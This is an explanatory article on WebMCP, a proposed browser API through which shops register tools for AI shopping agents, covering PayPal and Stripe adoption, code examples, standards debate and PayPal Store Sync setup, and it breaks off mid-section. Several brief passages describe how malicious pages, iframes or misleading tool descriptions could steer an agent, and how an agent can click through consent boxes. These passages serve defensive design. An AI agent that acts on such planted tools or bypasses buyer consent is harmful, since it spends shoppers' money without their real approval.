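# How PayPal and Stripe use WebMCP to let AI agents shop on merchants' sites

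## What PayPal and Stripe announced, and the problem WebMCP addresses

WebMCP is a proposed browser standard that lets a web page register functions for an AI agent to call. It is meant for browser agents, which are AI systems that use websites in a web browser on a user's behalf, for instance to find a pair of shoes and put them in a cart. Such an agent normally has to read a shop's pages and click through them as a person would. On a page with WebMCP, it can call a function the shop provides, such as one that searches the catalog.

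PayPal and Stripe both announced in September 2026 that they were using WebMCP. PayPal's *WebMCP is here* (2026) appeared on the company's developer blog on 16 September. PayPal is extending WebMCP support to merchants on Store Sync, its service for connecting a merchant's catalog, cart and orders to AI shopping assistants. The support comes through PayPal's JavaScript SDK, the code library that merchants load into their pages to take PayPal payments. *How Stripe is designing Checkout for AI agents* (Mecozzi and Kaliski, 2026), published on 22 September, described how Stripe had used WebMCP to speed up agent purchases in the browser through Stripe Checkout, a prebuilt payment page that merchants use in place of their own.

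PayPal's WebMCP feature will be optional and is "limited to Store Sync customers today", although PayPal refers to "every merchant" in the headline of its post. For other merchants, PayPal says only that it will "continue to test WebMCP based checkout across our merchant acceptance network" and give details on availability as more browsers support the standard. It gives them no release date. It also doesn't say when Store Sync merchants can switch the feature on, and it refers those who want it early to their account manager. The announcement is dated 16 September, which may not be when the tools went live in shops.

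Stripe seems further along than PayPal, at least from how it describes its work. On its product page, *Agentic commerce*, Stripe writes that it has built WebMCP into Checkout, and it offers the integration to businesses as a current feature.

The two companies also cover different parts of a purchase. PayPal's tools start in the storefront, where an agent can use them to search for products, select them, add them to the cart and start the checkout. At the handoff, the agent stops and the buyer signs in to PayPal, confirms how to pay, reviews the order and approves it. Stripe's tools are on the payment page, so if a shop's only WebMCP support comes from Stripe Checkout, the agent still has to click through the product pages.

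Other companies adopted WebMCP before PayPal and Stripe. Southern (2026), in *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites*, reported on 28 August that OpenAI, Shopify and Cloudflare were putting the standard into live products. Shopify, which runs online shops for merchants, added tools to every storefront built with Liquid, its template language, in August and to its checkout in September, according to its December account, *Shipping WebMCP tools for storefronts and Checkout* (2026).

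An agent can use a site's tools only if its browser can pass them on. PayPal says the makers of Chrome, Edge and the browser inside the ChatGPT desktop app are enabling support. Chrome's support is through an origin trial, a time-limited programme that lets registered websites use an unfinished browser feature with real visitors. The trial starts with Chrome 149, according to Google's documentation site (Chrome for Developers, 2026).

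### How a browser agent buys something without WebMCP

Without WebMCP, the agent relies on browser automation, which means reading the page's screen or code, then clicking and typing as a person would. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026), a paper on telling web agents apart, sorts them by the representation of the page they mainly use. Some work from screenshots. Some read the DOM, the tree of elements that the browser builds from the page's code. Others read the accessibility tree, a more compact structure that lists buttons, links and form fields by role and label. Many agents combine these representations.

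The agent then has to turn what it has read into an action. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026), a paper on the security of browser agents, describes how this works. The harness, meaning the ordinary software around the language model, attaches an identifier to each element on the page. The model outputs an action that uses one of these identifiers, such as a click on element 1582, and the harness performs it. An agent that works from screenshots has to give screen coordinates instead. Either way, the page changes after the click and the harness captures it again. The model then has to determine whether the click had the intended effect before it chooses the next action.

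An agent has to repeat this loop many times to make a purchase. It has to find the search box, fill it in, submit it and read the results, then open a product, pick a size, add it to the cart, and fill in the address, shipping and payment forms. PayPal counted more than 30 such steps to buy a single gift card in its own test shop. The model has to process a new description of the page at most of these steps, which makes the purchase slow and expensive.

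Errors accumulate in the same way. Chrome for Developers attributes this to each step being open to the agent's interpretation. For example, if each step succeeded 99% of the time and the agent could never recover from a mistake, it would complete 30 steps only about 74% of the time. Real agents correct many of their mistakes, and the better ones now finish most purchases. In a Shopify benchmark, browser automation completed 56 of 60 checkouts. But each correction takes extra steps, which slows the agent down.

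Kaliski (2026), in *Building safe Payment Infrastructure for the autonomous economy*, a talk by the Stripe engineer who co-wrote the September post, sorts the mistakes by what they do to the buyer:

- The agent buys in the wrong place, such as an Amazon lookalike on another domain.
- It buys the wrong thing, an orange T-shirt where the buyer wanted purple.
- It has the wrong amount, because the price it read off the page left out tax or was in another currency.
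- It gives the wrong credential, as when a pasted card number reaches the wrong destination.

With WebMCP, a shop's tool can return the exact item and the total as data, so an agent has much less to guess about the product and price. WebMCP doesn't protect against lookalike shops, because a fraudulent page can register tools too.

Many merchants also need the buyer's explicit input or consent before an order can become final. An agent clicking through a page made for people gets no structured signal that it has reached such a point, a problem Shopify regards as critical. A tool can provide that signal by returning a result that prompts the agent to bring in the buyer.

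The payment companies have their own figures on the cost of browser automation, but an earlier academic comparison comes from researchers who weren't selling a checkout product. For *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025) built four simulated shops at the University of Mannheim, stocked them with 4,421 real product offers and gave agents 91 tasks, from finding a named processor to completing an order. One agent used the accessibility tree to click through the shops' HTML pages. The others had structured access: a search index of the shops' pages, functions on each shop's server, or a standard endpoint that takes questions in plain language. The researchers ran every agent with four language models and averaged the results.

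The clicking agent took 291 seconds per task, compared with 50 to 62 seconds for the others. It used about 241,000 tokens, the units of text by which model providers charge, while the others used between 47,000 and 140,000. It was also less accurate, with an F1 score of 0.67 compared with 0.75 to 0.77 for the others. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and penalises both wrong products and missed ones. The gap was wider on cart and checkout tasks, where the clicking agent scored 0.77 and the agent that called functions on the shops' servers scored 0.92.

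Some of the gap reflects search quality, because the structured agents had a better search engine that matched by meaning, while the clicking agent used each shop's ordinary search box. On vague requests, such as a keyboard suited to working with a laptop remotely, the clicking agent (0.63) beat the one that called server functions (0.59). The models date from 2025, and no agent in the study used WebMCP. The direction of the result probably carries over for well-defined tasks, and paying for a filled cart is among the most well-defined tasks in shopping.

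Special functions may still be useful even if better models stop misreading pages, because those models may be slow. In the Mannheim data on searches for specific products, GPT-5 was more accurate at clicking than the older GPT-4.1 (0.83 against 0.74), but Steiner and colleagues measured 624 seconds per task for GPT-5 against 92 for GPT-4.1. Shopify accepts that models will improve, but argues on grounds of cost that people shouldn't need a frontier model to browse a shop. With clear tools, it says, a small model might do, perhaps one running on the buyer's own device. Shopify has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but the point about cost seems right.

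### Tools, MCP and WebMCP

Under WebMCP, a page offers functions called tools, which an agent can call instead of looking for buttons to click. Each tool has a name, a plain-language description and a defined input format. A shop might offer a tool named "add to cart", described as adding a product to the buyer's cart, that takes a product number and a quantity. The model uses the description to decide whether the tool fits the task, then supplies the two values. The harness calls the tool, and the shop's code adds the product and returns a result, such as the new contents of the cart.

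The idea comes from the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic proposed for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, usually through a server. PayPal adopted it early. In April 2025, Mehrotra (2025) announced in *PayPal Begins Rollout of MCP Servers to Accelerate Agentic Commerce* that the company was placing its services on an MCP server. An agent that uses a merchant's MCP server connects directly, calling the merchant's servers without opening its web page.

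WebMCP moves the tools into the page itself. Despite the name, it is neither an extension of MCP nor a replacement for it, as Klepper and Kulikowski (2026), in *When to use WebMCP and MCP*, explain on behalf of the Chrome team. They call it a set of "MCP-inspired" interfaces, made for the browser and without some of the server-side parts. The browser sits between page and agent. According to Brosset (2026), in *WebMCP updates clarifications and next steps*, the site's developers write ordinary JavaScript functions, and the browser translates them into MCP's format for the agent. The main differences, following Klepper and Kulikowski, are these:

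| | MCP | WebMCP |
|---|---|---|
| Where the tools live | On a server | In a web page |
| Who can call them | Any MCP client | An agent with access to the open page |
| Availability | Whenever the server is running | Until the user leaves or closes the page |
| Login | Separate credentials | The session the user already has on the site |
| What the user sees | Nothing, or a panel in the agent's app | The merchant's own website |

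A WebMCP tool runs in the buyer's own session, so if the buyer has signed in and has a half-filled cart, the agent works with that account and cart. An agent must visit a site to find out whether it has any tools, which Chrome for Developers lists as a known limitation. WebMCP can therefore help an agent that has already reached a shop, but it won't bring one there. PayPal writes that the integration lets merchants reach customers through ChatGPT and compatible browsers. This is best read as meaning that the integration makes agents' visits more likely to end in a sale.

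WebMCP is easy to confuse with MCP servers that automate a browser, such as the one for the automation program Playwright, which lets an agent take screenshots and click. *WebMCP for Beginners* (2026), from the documentation of the open-source AI agent goose, explains that browser automation works on any website but requires the agent to interpret what it sees, while WebMCP needs no such interpretation but works only on sites that implement it.

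WebMCP is also unfinished, and Google warns developers that the design may still change. The draft specification, Web Machine Learning Community Group's *WebMCP*, has editors from Microsoft and Google. It carries a notice that it is neither a standard of the W3C, the web's main standards body, nor on the track to become one.

### Store Sync, Agent Ready and Stripe Checkout

PayPal's two services are about a year older than its WebMCP announcement. PayPal (2025) announced their launch on 28 October 2025 under the joint name "agentic commerce services", but neither was fully available yet. Merchants could sign up for Store Sync that day but would be enrolled later. PayPal planned to have merchants' products appear in the AI search engine Perplexity before the end of the year and promised Agent Ready for early 2026.

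Store Sync gives AI shopping assistants access to a merchant's catalog and order management, so they can find products, manage a cart and place orders that arrive in the merchant's existing order system. In the original design, the customer can do all this without leaving the assistant. PayPal's June 2026 documentation limits Store Sync to physical goods sold in dollars to customers in the United States. Partners have extended its reach. In April 2026, Commerce (2026), the parent company of the shop platform BigCommerce, announced an integration that connects BigCommerce merchants to Microsoft Copilot, Meta and Perplexity. WebMCP gives the same merchants a second way to sell through AI agents, on their own websites.

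Agent Ready, the smaller step, lets merchants accept payments that start in AI assistants with few changes to their existing PayPal setup. PayPal handles security and compatibility with the different AI platforms. Agent Ready suits merchants who don't want to expose their whole catalog. The headline of the September post can be confusing because it uses "agent-ready" as an ordinary adjective, but the feature it describes is for Store Sync merchants and isn't available to those who have only Agent Ready.

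Stripe built WebMCP support into Stripe Checkout, the page where merchants send buyers after they fill their carts, so merchants don't have to write payment tools themselves. Stripe recommends that businesses that want to sell to agents start with Checkout, and names Muse and Instinct as browser agents that can buy there.

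## How a web page offers tools to an agent

The browser handles a tool the same way whether PayPal, Stripe or a merchant's own developers wrote it. When the page registers the tool, the browser checks its definition, then stores the tool for agents to find and call.

### Registering a tool

A page registers a tool through `document.modelContext`, an object that the browser provides to scripts on secure (HTTPS) pages. An invented shop that sells mugs might let agents fill a cart like this:

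```js
const controller = new AbortController();

await document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: 'add_to_cart',
  description: 'Adds a product to the cart. Does not place an order.',
  inputSchema: {
    type: 'object',
    properties: {
      productId: { type: 'string' },
      quantity: { type: 'integer', minimum: 1, maximum: 10 }
    },
    required: ['productId', 'quantity']
  },
  annotations: {},   // no hints: the tool changes the cart
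  execute: async ({ productId, quantity }, { signal }) => {
    if (!Number.isInteger(quantity) || quantity < 1 || quantity > 10) {
      return { error: 'quantity must be a whole number from 1 to 10',
               code: 'BAD_QUANTITY', retryable: true };
    }
    return await shop.addToCart(productId, quantity, signal);
  }
}, { signal: controller.signal });
```

The definition has five main parts. The rules here follow the April 2026 draft by the Web Machine Learning Community Group:

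| Part | What it holds | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| `name` | The identifier an agent uses to call the tool | 1 to 128 characters, using only unaccented letters, digits, underscores, hyphens and full stops; no two tools on a page may share one |
| `description` | What the tool does, in plain language | Must not be empty |
| `inputSchema` | The input the tool accepts, in JSON Schema, a common format for describing data | Must convert to JSON text |
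| `execute` | The function that runs when an agent calls the tool | Required |
| `annotations` | Hints about the tool's effects, such as `readOnlyHint` | Optional; every hint is false by default |

A page can also supply a `title`, a label for the browser to show to people. If a definition breaks one of the rules, registration fails with an error and agents never see the tool. A shop that writes its own tools and also loads a payment company's script could break the rule on duplicate names, since the shop's code and the script might both try to register a tool called `add_to_cart`.

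The April draft let a page leave out the input schema, but *Imperative API* (Klepper and Beaufort, 2026), Google's current reference for developers, lists it as required. The schema is worth writing carefully in any case, because the model never reads the code behind a tool. For the same reason, the mug shop states in its description that the tool doesn't place an order.

In April `readOnlyHint` was the only hint in the draft. Google's reference now has four:

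- `readOnlyHint` marks a tool that only reads information, such as a catalog search.
- `untrustedContentHint` marks output that may include other people's text, such as customer reviews, so that the agent treats it with suspicion.
- `consequentialHint` marks an action that is significant or hard to reverse, such as placing an order, so that the agent or browser can ask the user first.
- `debugging`, available from Chrome 156, marks a tool for developers, which shopping agents can then ignore.

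The mug shop sets none of these hints for `add_to_cart`, because the tool changes the cart but the buyer can easily undo it. A hint only has an effect if the agent acts on it. Chrome for Developers offers an example extension that always trusts the hints, but a commercial agent may treat them differently, and a merchant cannot make it ask the buyer for confirmation.

### Finding the tool and calling it

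The browser passes the page's tools to its own agent. An agent that runs as a script in the page, such as a shop's chat assistant, can get them by calling `getTools()`, which returns a list in alphabetical order. The browser sends an event when the list changes, so an agent can discover tools added during a visit.

Many shops load parts of a page late, so an agent may look for tools before the page has registered them. Klepper and Beaufort write that, from Chrome 160, the page can use `waitForToolsUntil()` to signal to browser agents that it's still registering tools, and the agents then wait up to 10 seconds.

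Suppose the buyer has asked for two blue mugs and the agent has already found the product. It calls `add_to_cart` with this input:

```json
{ "productId": "mug-blue", "quantity": 2 }
```

The shop's `execute` function runs in the open page, under the buyer's login, and returns the state of the cart:

```json
{ "itemsInCart": 2, "subtotal": "24.00", "currency": "USD" }
```

Now suppose the agent sends `"quantity": "two"` instead. This breaks the schema, but the shop shouldn't count on the browser to stop it. In the April draft, a call simply runs the page's function, with no step in which the browser compares the input with the schema. Tiwari (2026), in *WebMCP in 2026*, a post on the blog of MCP Playground, a free tool for testing MCP servers, still listed schema validation among the open questions in August. The tests that browser makers share, which Searchfox lists, do include one requiring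 the input to be a JSON object, so a call that sent only the bare text "mug-blue" should fail before the shop's code runs. Everything finer than that is the shop's job. The mug shop checks the quantity itself and returns:

```json
{ "error": "quantity must be a whole number from 1 to 10",
  "code": "BAD_QUANTITY", "retryable": true }
```

The agent can read this and try again with the number 2. The developer reference specification.website recommends returning errors as data this way. If the function throws an error instead, the agent receives only a generic "UnknownError", without the reason. The worst option is to report a failure as a success, since the agent may then go to checkout with an empty cart.

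The check in the page helps the agent correct itself but provides no security. A tool acts as the logged-in buyer, so the shop's server has to check prices, stock and permissions as it would after a click.

The buyer or the agent can also cancel a call while it's running. The browser then triggers the `signal` that `execute` received, and the mug shop passes this on to its network request. The request may already have reached the server, so it would be sensible for the shop to read the cart again before reporting that nothing happened.

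When a tool moves the buyer to another page, `executeTool()`, the command a script uses to run a tool, returns `null` instead of data. An agent that calls a "go to checkout" tool must therefore look at the new page to find out where it is and which tools it has there.

From Chrome 159, a page can also declare the format of a tool's result in an `outputSchema`. Klepper and Beaufort suggest including one for search tools that return product numbers for later calls and, to save tokens, omitting it for actions that change something. The mug shop would add one to its catalog search but not to `add_to_cart`.

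### Removing the tool

A page removes a tool by triggering the abort signal it supplied at registration, since WebMCP has no "unregister" command. The mug shop does this by calling `controller.abort()`. It might do so when the buyer reaches the payment step and the cart should no longer change. Chrome 153 and later let a running call finish after its tool is removed, whereas earlier versions cancelled the call.

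Tools also disappear when the buyer leaves the page. The mugs stay in the cart if the shop stores the cart on its server, but the next page has to register `add_to_cart` again before agents can use it there.

### What has changed since the early drafts

Many guides still show the interface under its old name, `navigator.modelContext`. The April draft used that name, which attaches the interface to an object for the browser as a whole. It later moved to `document.modelContext`, which belongs to the individual page. Tiwari dates the move to July, but specification.website already gave the new name on 29 May. Chrome 150 deprecated the old name, though both worked during the trial. Browser makers have since prepared to drop the old one. Mozilla's *Sync PR 61186* records a change to the shared tests titled "Remove navigator.modelContext". Code written today should look for the `document` version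 first and fall back on the `navigator` version only if necessary. Tutorials that use `provideContext()` are even older, as the group removed that method in March.

The way a tool asks the user for confirmation has changed too, and this matters more to a shop. In the April draft, the `execute` function could call `requestUserInteraction` to pause and ask the buyer a question, but the draft did not yet specify the steps a browser should follow. W3C (2026) minutes from June show the group discussing a proposal from Brandon Walderman, a Microsoft engineer, to replace it with `requestUserInput`, as part of work on human oversight for agents outside the browser. Google's current reference has neither method, and `execute` receives only its input and the cancellation signal. Chrome's overview page, updated in October, still mentions a command for requesting user interaction, so a developer could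 easily write code for a method that the browser no longer has.

For now, a shop can set `consequentialHint` and leave confirmation to the agent or browser. It can also show its own confirmation box from inside `execute` and return a result only after someone clicks, but a browser agent can usually click it too. A step that needs the buyer's own login or passkey is much better evidence of consent.

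### Turning a form into a tool

The mug shop's method, in which a script registers each tool, is called the imperative API. The alternative is the declarative API, which turns an ordinary web form into a tool by adding attributes to its HTML. Klepper and Beaufort (2026), in *Declarative API*, set out how it works. For the mug shop it might look like this:

```html
<form toolname="add_to_cart"
      tooldescription="Adds a product to the cart."
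      action="/cart">
  <input type="hidden" name="productId" value="mug-blue">
  <label for="qty">Quantity</label>
  <input id="qty" type="number" name="quantity" min="1" max="10" required>
  <button type="submit">Add to cart</button>
</form>
```

The browser builds the input schema from the form's fields. It takes each field's description from the label, unless the developer supplies one in `toolparamdescription`. When an agent calls the tool, the browser moves to the form and fills it in where the buyer can see it. Chrome also draws a dashed outline around the form and its submit button.

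By default, it then stops, and the buyer has to press the button. Adding `toolautosubmit` lets the agent's call submit the form too. Because the default leaves the last step to the buyer without any extra code, a shop could sensibly allow automatic submission for a search form but not for a form that places an order. If the shop has a script that handles submissions, the script can check `agentInvoked` to see whether an agent started this one, and can return a result with `respondWith()`.

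Forms are less suited to shop tasks that don't involve filling in and submitting one, such as changing the colour of a mug in a preview or filtering a list without reloading the page. Dominic Farolino, a Google engineer who works on the proposal, made this point to the Technical Architecture Group (TAG), which reviews the design of new web features for the W3C. In August, according to the record of that review, W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026), Farolino reported about 172 million registrations of imperative tools in the Chrome trial and only about 20,000 of declarative ones. A page registers its tools again each time it loads, so these figures reflect traffic more than the number of sites. A few large platforms could account for most of the gap.

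The declarative API is also less settled. Its section was a placeholder in the April draft, and Tiwari found that it still was in August. A shop that tries both APIs should avoid offering the same action through both a form and a script, because the agent will have no way to tell which one to use.

### Tools inside embedded frames

A web page can show another page in a frame called an iframe. Payment companies often put buttons and card fields in iframes that load from their own domains, so the merchant's scripts can't read the card number. WebMCP has a special rule for frames like these.

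By default, an iframe from another site can't register tools at all. The merchant's page has to give permission by adding `allow="tools"` to the frame:

```html
<iframe src="https://pay.example/button" allow="tools"></iframe>
```

The rule lets the merchant decide which outside companies may offer tools on the page. Without it, any advertisement or review widget on a product page could register its own "add to cart" or "pay now" tool and offer it to the agent.

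A separate setting, `exposedTo`, controls which other sites can see and call a tool. Scripts from another site can't use the tool unless the code inside the frame lists that site in `exposedTo` when it registers the tool. For a shop's own AI assistant to call a payment tool in the frame above, the shop has to allow the frame to register tools, the payment company has to list the shop in `exposedTo`, and the assistant has to name the payment company's site when it calls `getTools()`.

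The community group agreed on this combination on 16 April, according to W3C minutes. In the discussion, Farolino said that the embedded page should check which site is embedding it. Another participant worried about attacks in which a site deliberately embeds another to cause confusion. For example, a fake shop might surround a real payment frame with misleading product tools. The merchant's permission offers no protection when the merchant is the attacker, so the payment company has to know which shops its frame appears on.

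A missing `allow="tools"` attribute can be hard to notice because the payment button still works for people. An agent can still click the button too, but it has to read the screen to do so instead of calling a tool. A merchant needs the attribute only when the payment company's code runs inside that company's iframe. A script that the merchant loads directly into the page, such as PayPal's SDK, counts as part of the merchant's site and can register tools there without special permission. A payment page that fills the whole tab doesn't need the attribute either, because it isn't in a frame.

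### What WebMCP asks of a site

An agent has to open a page to learn what tools the page offers, so the tools it finds depend on where the shop registers them. If the shop registers its catalog search only on product pages, an agent that lands on the home page won't know the search exists.

Chrome for Developers also warns that complex sites will probably need restructuring or additional JavaScript. Adding the tool to the mug shop was easy because the shop already had a function for adding to the cart, and the tool only needed to call it. In many shops, that logic is mixed into the code for the button that triggers it, and a developer has to separate the two first. Writing a second version for agents would be quicker, but the two versions may end up behaving differently, for instance if only the button applies a discount. Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledges the risk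 of duplicated work in its plan for the trial and hopes that most tools will be "thin wrappers" around existing code. React, Angular and Vue, three common frameworks for building web pages, have experimental support that adds and removes tools along with the parts of the page they belong to.

A server setting can disable WebMCP without any visible sign. According to Tiwari, the interface is missing from pages sent with the header `Origin-Agent-Cluster: ?0`, which turns off a form of isolation between sites. Some older sites may still need that header.

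The third limit is that Google designed WebMCP mainly for a browser with a person present, though tools may also work in a headless browser, which runs without a visible window. Farolino told the TAG that the interface can't verify whether a human is in control. A merchant therefore shouldn't treat a tool call as a sign that the buyer is watching.

### Browser and assistant support in December 2026

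Support is still patchy, and for several products the latest public information is months old.

| Product | Status |
|---|---|
| Chrome | Origin trial planned for versions 149 to 156, with general release estimated for 157 |
| Edge | Origin trial with a listed end date of 17 November 2026; renewal unconfirmed |
| ChatGPT desktop browser | Support under way, according to PayPal in September |
| Gemini in Chrome | Support promised "soon" in May; start unconfirmed |
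| Firefox | No commitment; Mozilla is reconsidering its position |
| Safari | No support; Apple's browser engine team opposes the proposal |

Chrome's position matters most but is somewhat unclear. On 26 November, Google's reference page still linked to the origin trial but also described features for Chrome 159 and 160, which come after the trial's planned end, so development is clearly continuing. Google doesn't appear to have announced an extension of the trial or a general release, and the figure of 157 was only an estimate. The safest check is to open the shop in an ordinary copy of Chrome, with no experimental settings, and see whether `document.modelContext` exists.

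To join an origin trial, a site's owner registers the domain and receives a token to put in the page or in the server's response. Microsoft's trial page for Edge (2026) also offers third-party tokens, meant for companies whose content appears on many sites. A payment company could use one to enable its tools on the sites of merchants who haven't registered. Microsoft warns that it may change or stop the trial at any time, and that WebMCP may never become a permanent feature of Edge.

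A browser that supports WebMCP is of little use unless its agent calls the tools. In May, Chrome for Developers' *15 updates from Google I/O 2026* (2026) said that Gemini in Chrome would soon support them. At the end of August, Tiwari wrote that no mainstream assistant used WebMCP, naming Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity. The next day, Southern reported that OpenAI was putting the standard into live products, and three weeks later PayPal named the ChatGPT desktop browser. ChatGPT support therefore seems likely, though the evidence comes from a partner and the trade press. Merchants can find out more by logging each tool call, since a shop may have working tools for months before many agents use them.

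Chromium's plan covers desktop computers and Android but has no entry for iPhones, where Chrome generally runs on WebKit, Apple's browser engine. A shop with mostly iPhone customers will get little from WebMCP unless Apple changes its position.

### Standards status and the objections

WebMCP is still a community group draft, not a W3C standard. Community groups exist to try out ideas, and anyone can join. W3C minutes from 20 August, for example, list Jay Mok of PayPal as a new participant. A standard would have to come from a working group, which has a formal charter and process.

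The community group discussed such a move in June. According to W3C minutes, the Mozilla representative had no strong opinion but thought it made sense for the work to advance. By September, W3C staff were trying to set up a working group on how web pages communicate with agentic browsers. The working group could adopt WebMCP, change it heavily or choose something else.

Apple's WebKit team formally opposed the proposal on 11 June. Its main argument, quoted by Grigsby (2026) in *Improvements to Web for AI Should Benefit All Users*, is that when an agent struggles with a site, "that is a gap in the page's own semantics". WebKit wants to close such gaps in HTML and in ARIA, the labels that describe a page to screen readers, so that disabled users benefit too. The team also doubts that tools will be as reliable as promised, because the agent still has to interpret a tool's name and description,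 and nothing guarantees the description is true (quoted by Hidde in *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics*).

Yoav Weiss, who is deploying WebMCP on Shopify's storefronts, replied in the TAG's review that better HTML could help but couldn't replace tools. Shopify's tools search the catalog, switch between versions of a product and look up store policies, and standardising a label for every action like these would take years. His argument seems right for a shop that wants to serve agents soon. But WebKit's point about accessibility is still valid, and clear labels also help the many agents that don't use WebMCP.

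Mozilla has moved closer to supporting the proposal. *WebMCP's open question, answered from accessibility* (Osman, 2026) reported that a Mozilla reviewer suggested a neutral position in June. Farolino, of Google, wrote in August that Mozilla supported the imperative API in particular, and in October that Google was working with Mozilla on changes to win its backing. Both statements are Google's account of Mozilla's view, and Mozilla's updated position was still pending in late October.

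The TAG hadn't finished its review by then either. In interim comments published on 26 October, it accepted that browser agents can be slow, brittle and expensive, and that WebMCP addresses these problems. Its members had not agreed on how much weight to give each concern, but they wanted the concerns dealt with before WebMCP ships. One is that sites might build functions that only agents can reach, leaving people unable to see which tools a page offers. Some members also want the declarative version fully worked out before the imperative one ships. That would be awkward for shops, because almost all the tools in use today are imperative. The TAG also asked whether there was time to change the name, perhaps to "Tools", because the proposal has so little to do with MCP.

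## Setting up a Store Sync shop and following one purchase

A shop that wants PayPal's WebMCP tools has to join Store Sync first. The merchant has six things to do:

1. Check that the shop is eligible and ask PayPal for access.
2. Give PayPal a product catalog.
3. Build the cart and order functions that PayPal's servers will call.
4. Add the PayPal JavaScript SDK to the shop's pages, or update it.
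5. Ask PayPal for WebMCP.
6. Test the catalog, the cart and a full purchase.

PayPal has published detailed instructions for the first three steps and for taking ordinary payments with the SDK. For WebMCP, it has published only the September announcement, in which it promises "little to no development". That may well be true for a merchant already on Store Sync, but a merchant starting from nothing has to do all the work in steps 2 and 3 unless its shop platform does it. For a merchant joining only for WebMCP, it makes sense to ask about step 5 before building anything.

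### Who can join

PayPal's *Store Sync overview* lists four conditions. The merchant must:

- already be a PayPal merchant;
- sell physical goods to customers in the United States, in US dollars;
- use Orders v2, PayPal's interface for creating orders and collecting payment, or be able to support it;
- have a product catalog that it can share with PayPal.

PayPal also excludes digital goods and subscriptions. The rules seem to have held through 2026, since PayPal's documentation listed the same limits on goods, country and currency in March, June and August, and the company announced no new ones with WebMCP in September. Merchants can also meet the payment condition by using Braintree, a payment processor PayPal owns, instead of Orders v2, according to PayPal's guide to the cart functions.

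It is unclear whether a Store Sync shop can sell digital gift cards. PayPal tested WebMCP with a gift-card purchase, but under these rules a Store Sync shop couldn't sell that card if it was digital. However, *Agentic Commerce*, a setup guide from the shop platform UltraCart, lists digital goods and digital gift cards as eligible. A merchant who sells either should get a written answer from PayPal.

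PayPal describes availability as limited, so meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee a place. Merchants have to fill in a form and wait for PayPal's AI team to contact them.

### Connecting the catalog

The catalog is a table saved as a text file, with one row for each version of a product, so a mug in three colours takes up three rows. PayPal's *Create a product catalog* lists three formats merchants can use. The Google Product Feed, which many shops already produce for Google's shopping results, has seven required fields. PayPal's own format requires those seven and two more. OpenAI's format requires 17, including the seller's privacy policy, terms of service and return policy.

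PayPal's format is probably the best choice for a shop that already has a Google feed, because the two extra fields let the merchant keep a product out of agents' search results or checkout. For the blue mug from the earlier example, the main fields would be:

| Field | Example | Rule or advice |
|---|---|---|
| `id` | `mug-blue` | Unique to this version of the product |
| `item_group_id` | `mug` | The same for every colour of the mug |
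| `title` | Stoneware Mug - Blue | Should match the product page and include the colour or size |
| `description` | Blue stoneware mug, holds 12 oz | At least 25 characters |
| `link` | Address of the blue mug's page | Should open this version, not the general product page |
| `image_link` | Address of a photo | JPG or PNG, at least 300 by 300 pixels |
| `price` | `12.00 USD` | Currency must match the merchant's PayPal profile |
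| `availability` | `in_stock` | Otherwise `out_of_stock`, `preorder` or `backorder` |
| `is_eligible_search` | `true` | Lets agents find the product |
| `is_eligible_checkout` | `true` | Lets agents buy it, but only if the search field is also `true` |

PayPal says it can then download the file from a public web address, which it recommends, from a file server (FTP or SFTP), or from Amazon's or Google's cloud storage. The merchant must give the address and any password to its PayPal account manager or a partner company, and the account manager confirms when the catalog is live. A merchant with several storefronts must use a file server or cloud storage and add a file listing each storefront and its catalog.

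PayPal downloads the file once a day by default and advises merchants to update it at least that often. A shop that follows this advice can still have prices and stock levels in the catalog that are almost two days old, if PayPal downloads each daily file just before the next one is ready. The merchant can shorten this delay by writing the file shortly before the download or by asking the account manager for more frequent downloads.

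The merchant also has settings to complete in its PayPal account. In March, PayPal placed them under Business Tools, then Store Sync. There the merchant confirms the store's details, sets up the cart functions and verifies the result. The settings also include a switch for each AI platform that can receive the catalog. Every switch is on by default, so the merchant has to turn off any platform it wants to leave out.

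### Handling carts and orders

The catalog lets an agent find a product, but only the shop knows whether the product is still in stock and what it costs to ship to a given address. The merchant therefore builds three endpoints, which are addresses on its own server that PayPal's servers can call. With Orders v2 they work like this:

| PayPal's request | What the shop does with the cart | What it does with the PayPal order |
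|---|---|---|
| `POST /merchant-cart` | Creates it and calculates the total | Creates an order |
| `PUT /merchant-cart/{id}` | Replaces its contents | Updates the order's total |
| `POST /merchant-cart/{id}/checkout` | Completes the purchase | Captures the payment, meaning it collects the money |

With Braintree, PayPal sends a payment reference called a nonce at the last step, and the shop uses it to charge the buyer.

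Each request carries a signed token that identifies the merchant. PayPal's *Orders v2 integration* requires the shop to check the signature against PayPal's public key and confirm that the token hasn't expired. If the shop skips these checks, anyone who finds the address could send it carts.

The update request is easy to get wrong because it replaces the whole cart. Suppose a buyer with two mugs and a teapot in the cart removes the teapot. PayPal sends a new cart with only the mugs. If the shop's code merges the new cart with the old one, the teapot stays in and the buyer may pay for it.

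The shop is also responsible for the total. In its cart reference, PayPal gives the formula:

total = subtotal − discount + shipping + tax + handling + insurance − shipping discount + custom charges

Two mugs at $12.00 each, with $6.00 shipping and $2.40 tax, come to $32.40. This has to match the total in the PayPal order or the shop can't capture the payment. Extras such as gift wrapping can cause a mismatch because they count as custom charges, which have no field in Orders v2. If the buyer adds $3.00 of wrapping, the shop has to enter it in the PayPal order as handling or as a separate item, so that both totals are $35.40.

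When something is wrong with the cart itself, such as a sold-out item, the shop should normally still return a successful response and list the problem under `validation_issues`. It should keep HTTP error codes for technical faults and for requests it has to reject entirely. If the mug's price had gone up since the agent created the cart, the shop could return this:

```json
{
  "code": "PRICING_ERROR",
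  "type": "BUSINESS_RULE",
  "message": "Current price differs from cart price",
  "user_message": "The blue mug now costs $14.00, not $12.00. Keep it?",
  "variant_id": "mug-blue",
  "resolution_options": [
    { "action": "ACCEPT_NEW_PRICE",
      "label": "Pay $14.00",
      "metadata": { "auto_applicable": false } }
  ]
}
```

The `auto_applicable` field indicates whether the agent may apply a fix without asking the buyer. PayPal's *Response handling* always requires the agent to ask before accepting a higher price. It lets the agent correct an address without asking if the shop has supplied the correction, and by default also lets it suggest an alternative to a sold-out item. In one example from PayPal's *Integration use cases*, a blue T-shirt is sold out and the agent may move on to similar colours without asking. A shop whose customers care about colour should override this default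 by setting the field to `false`.

### Shop platforms that do some of the work

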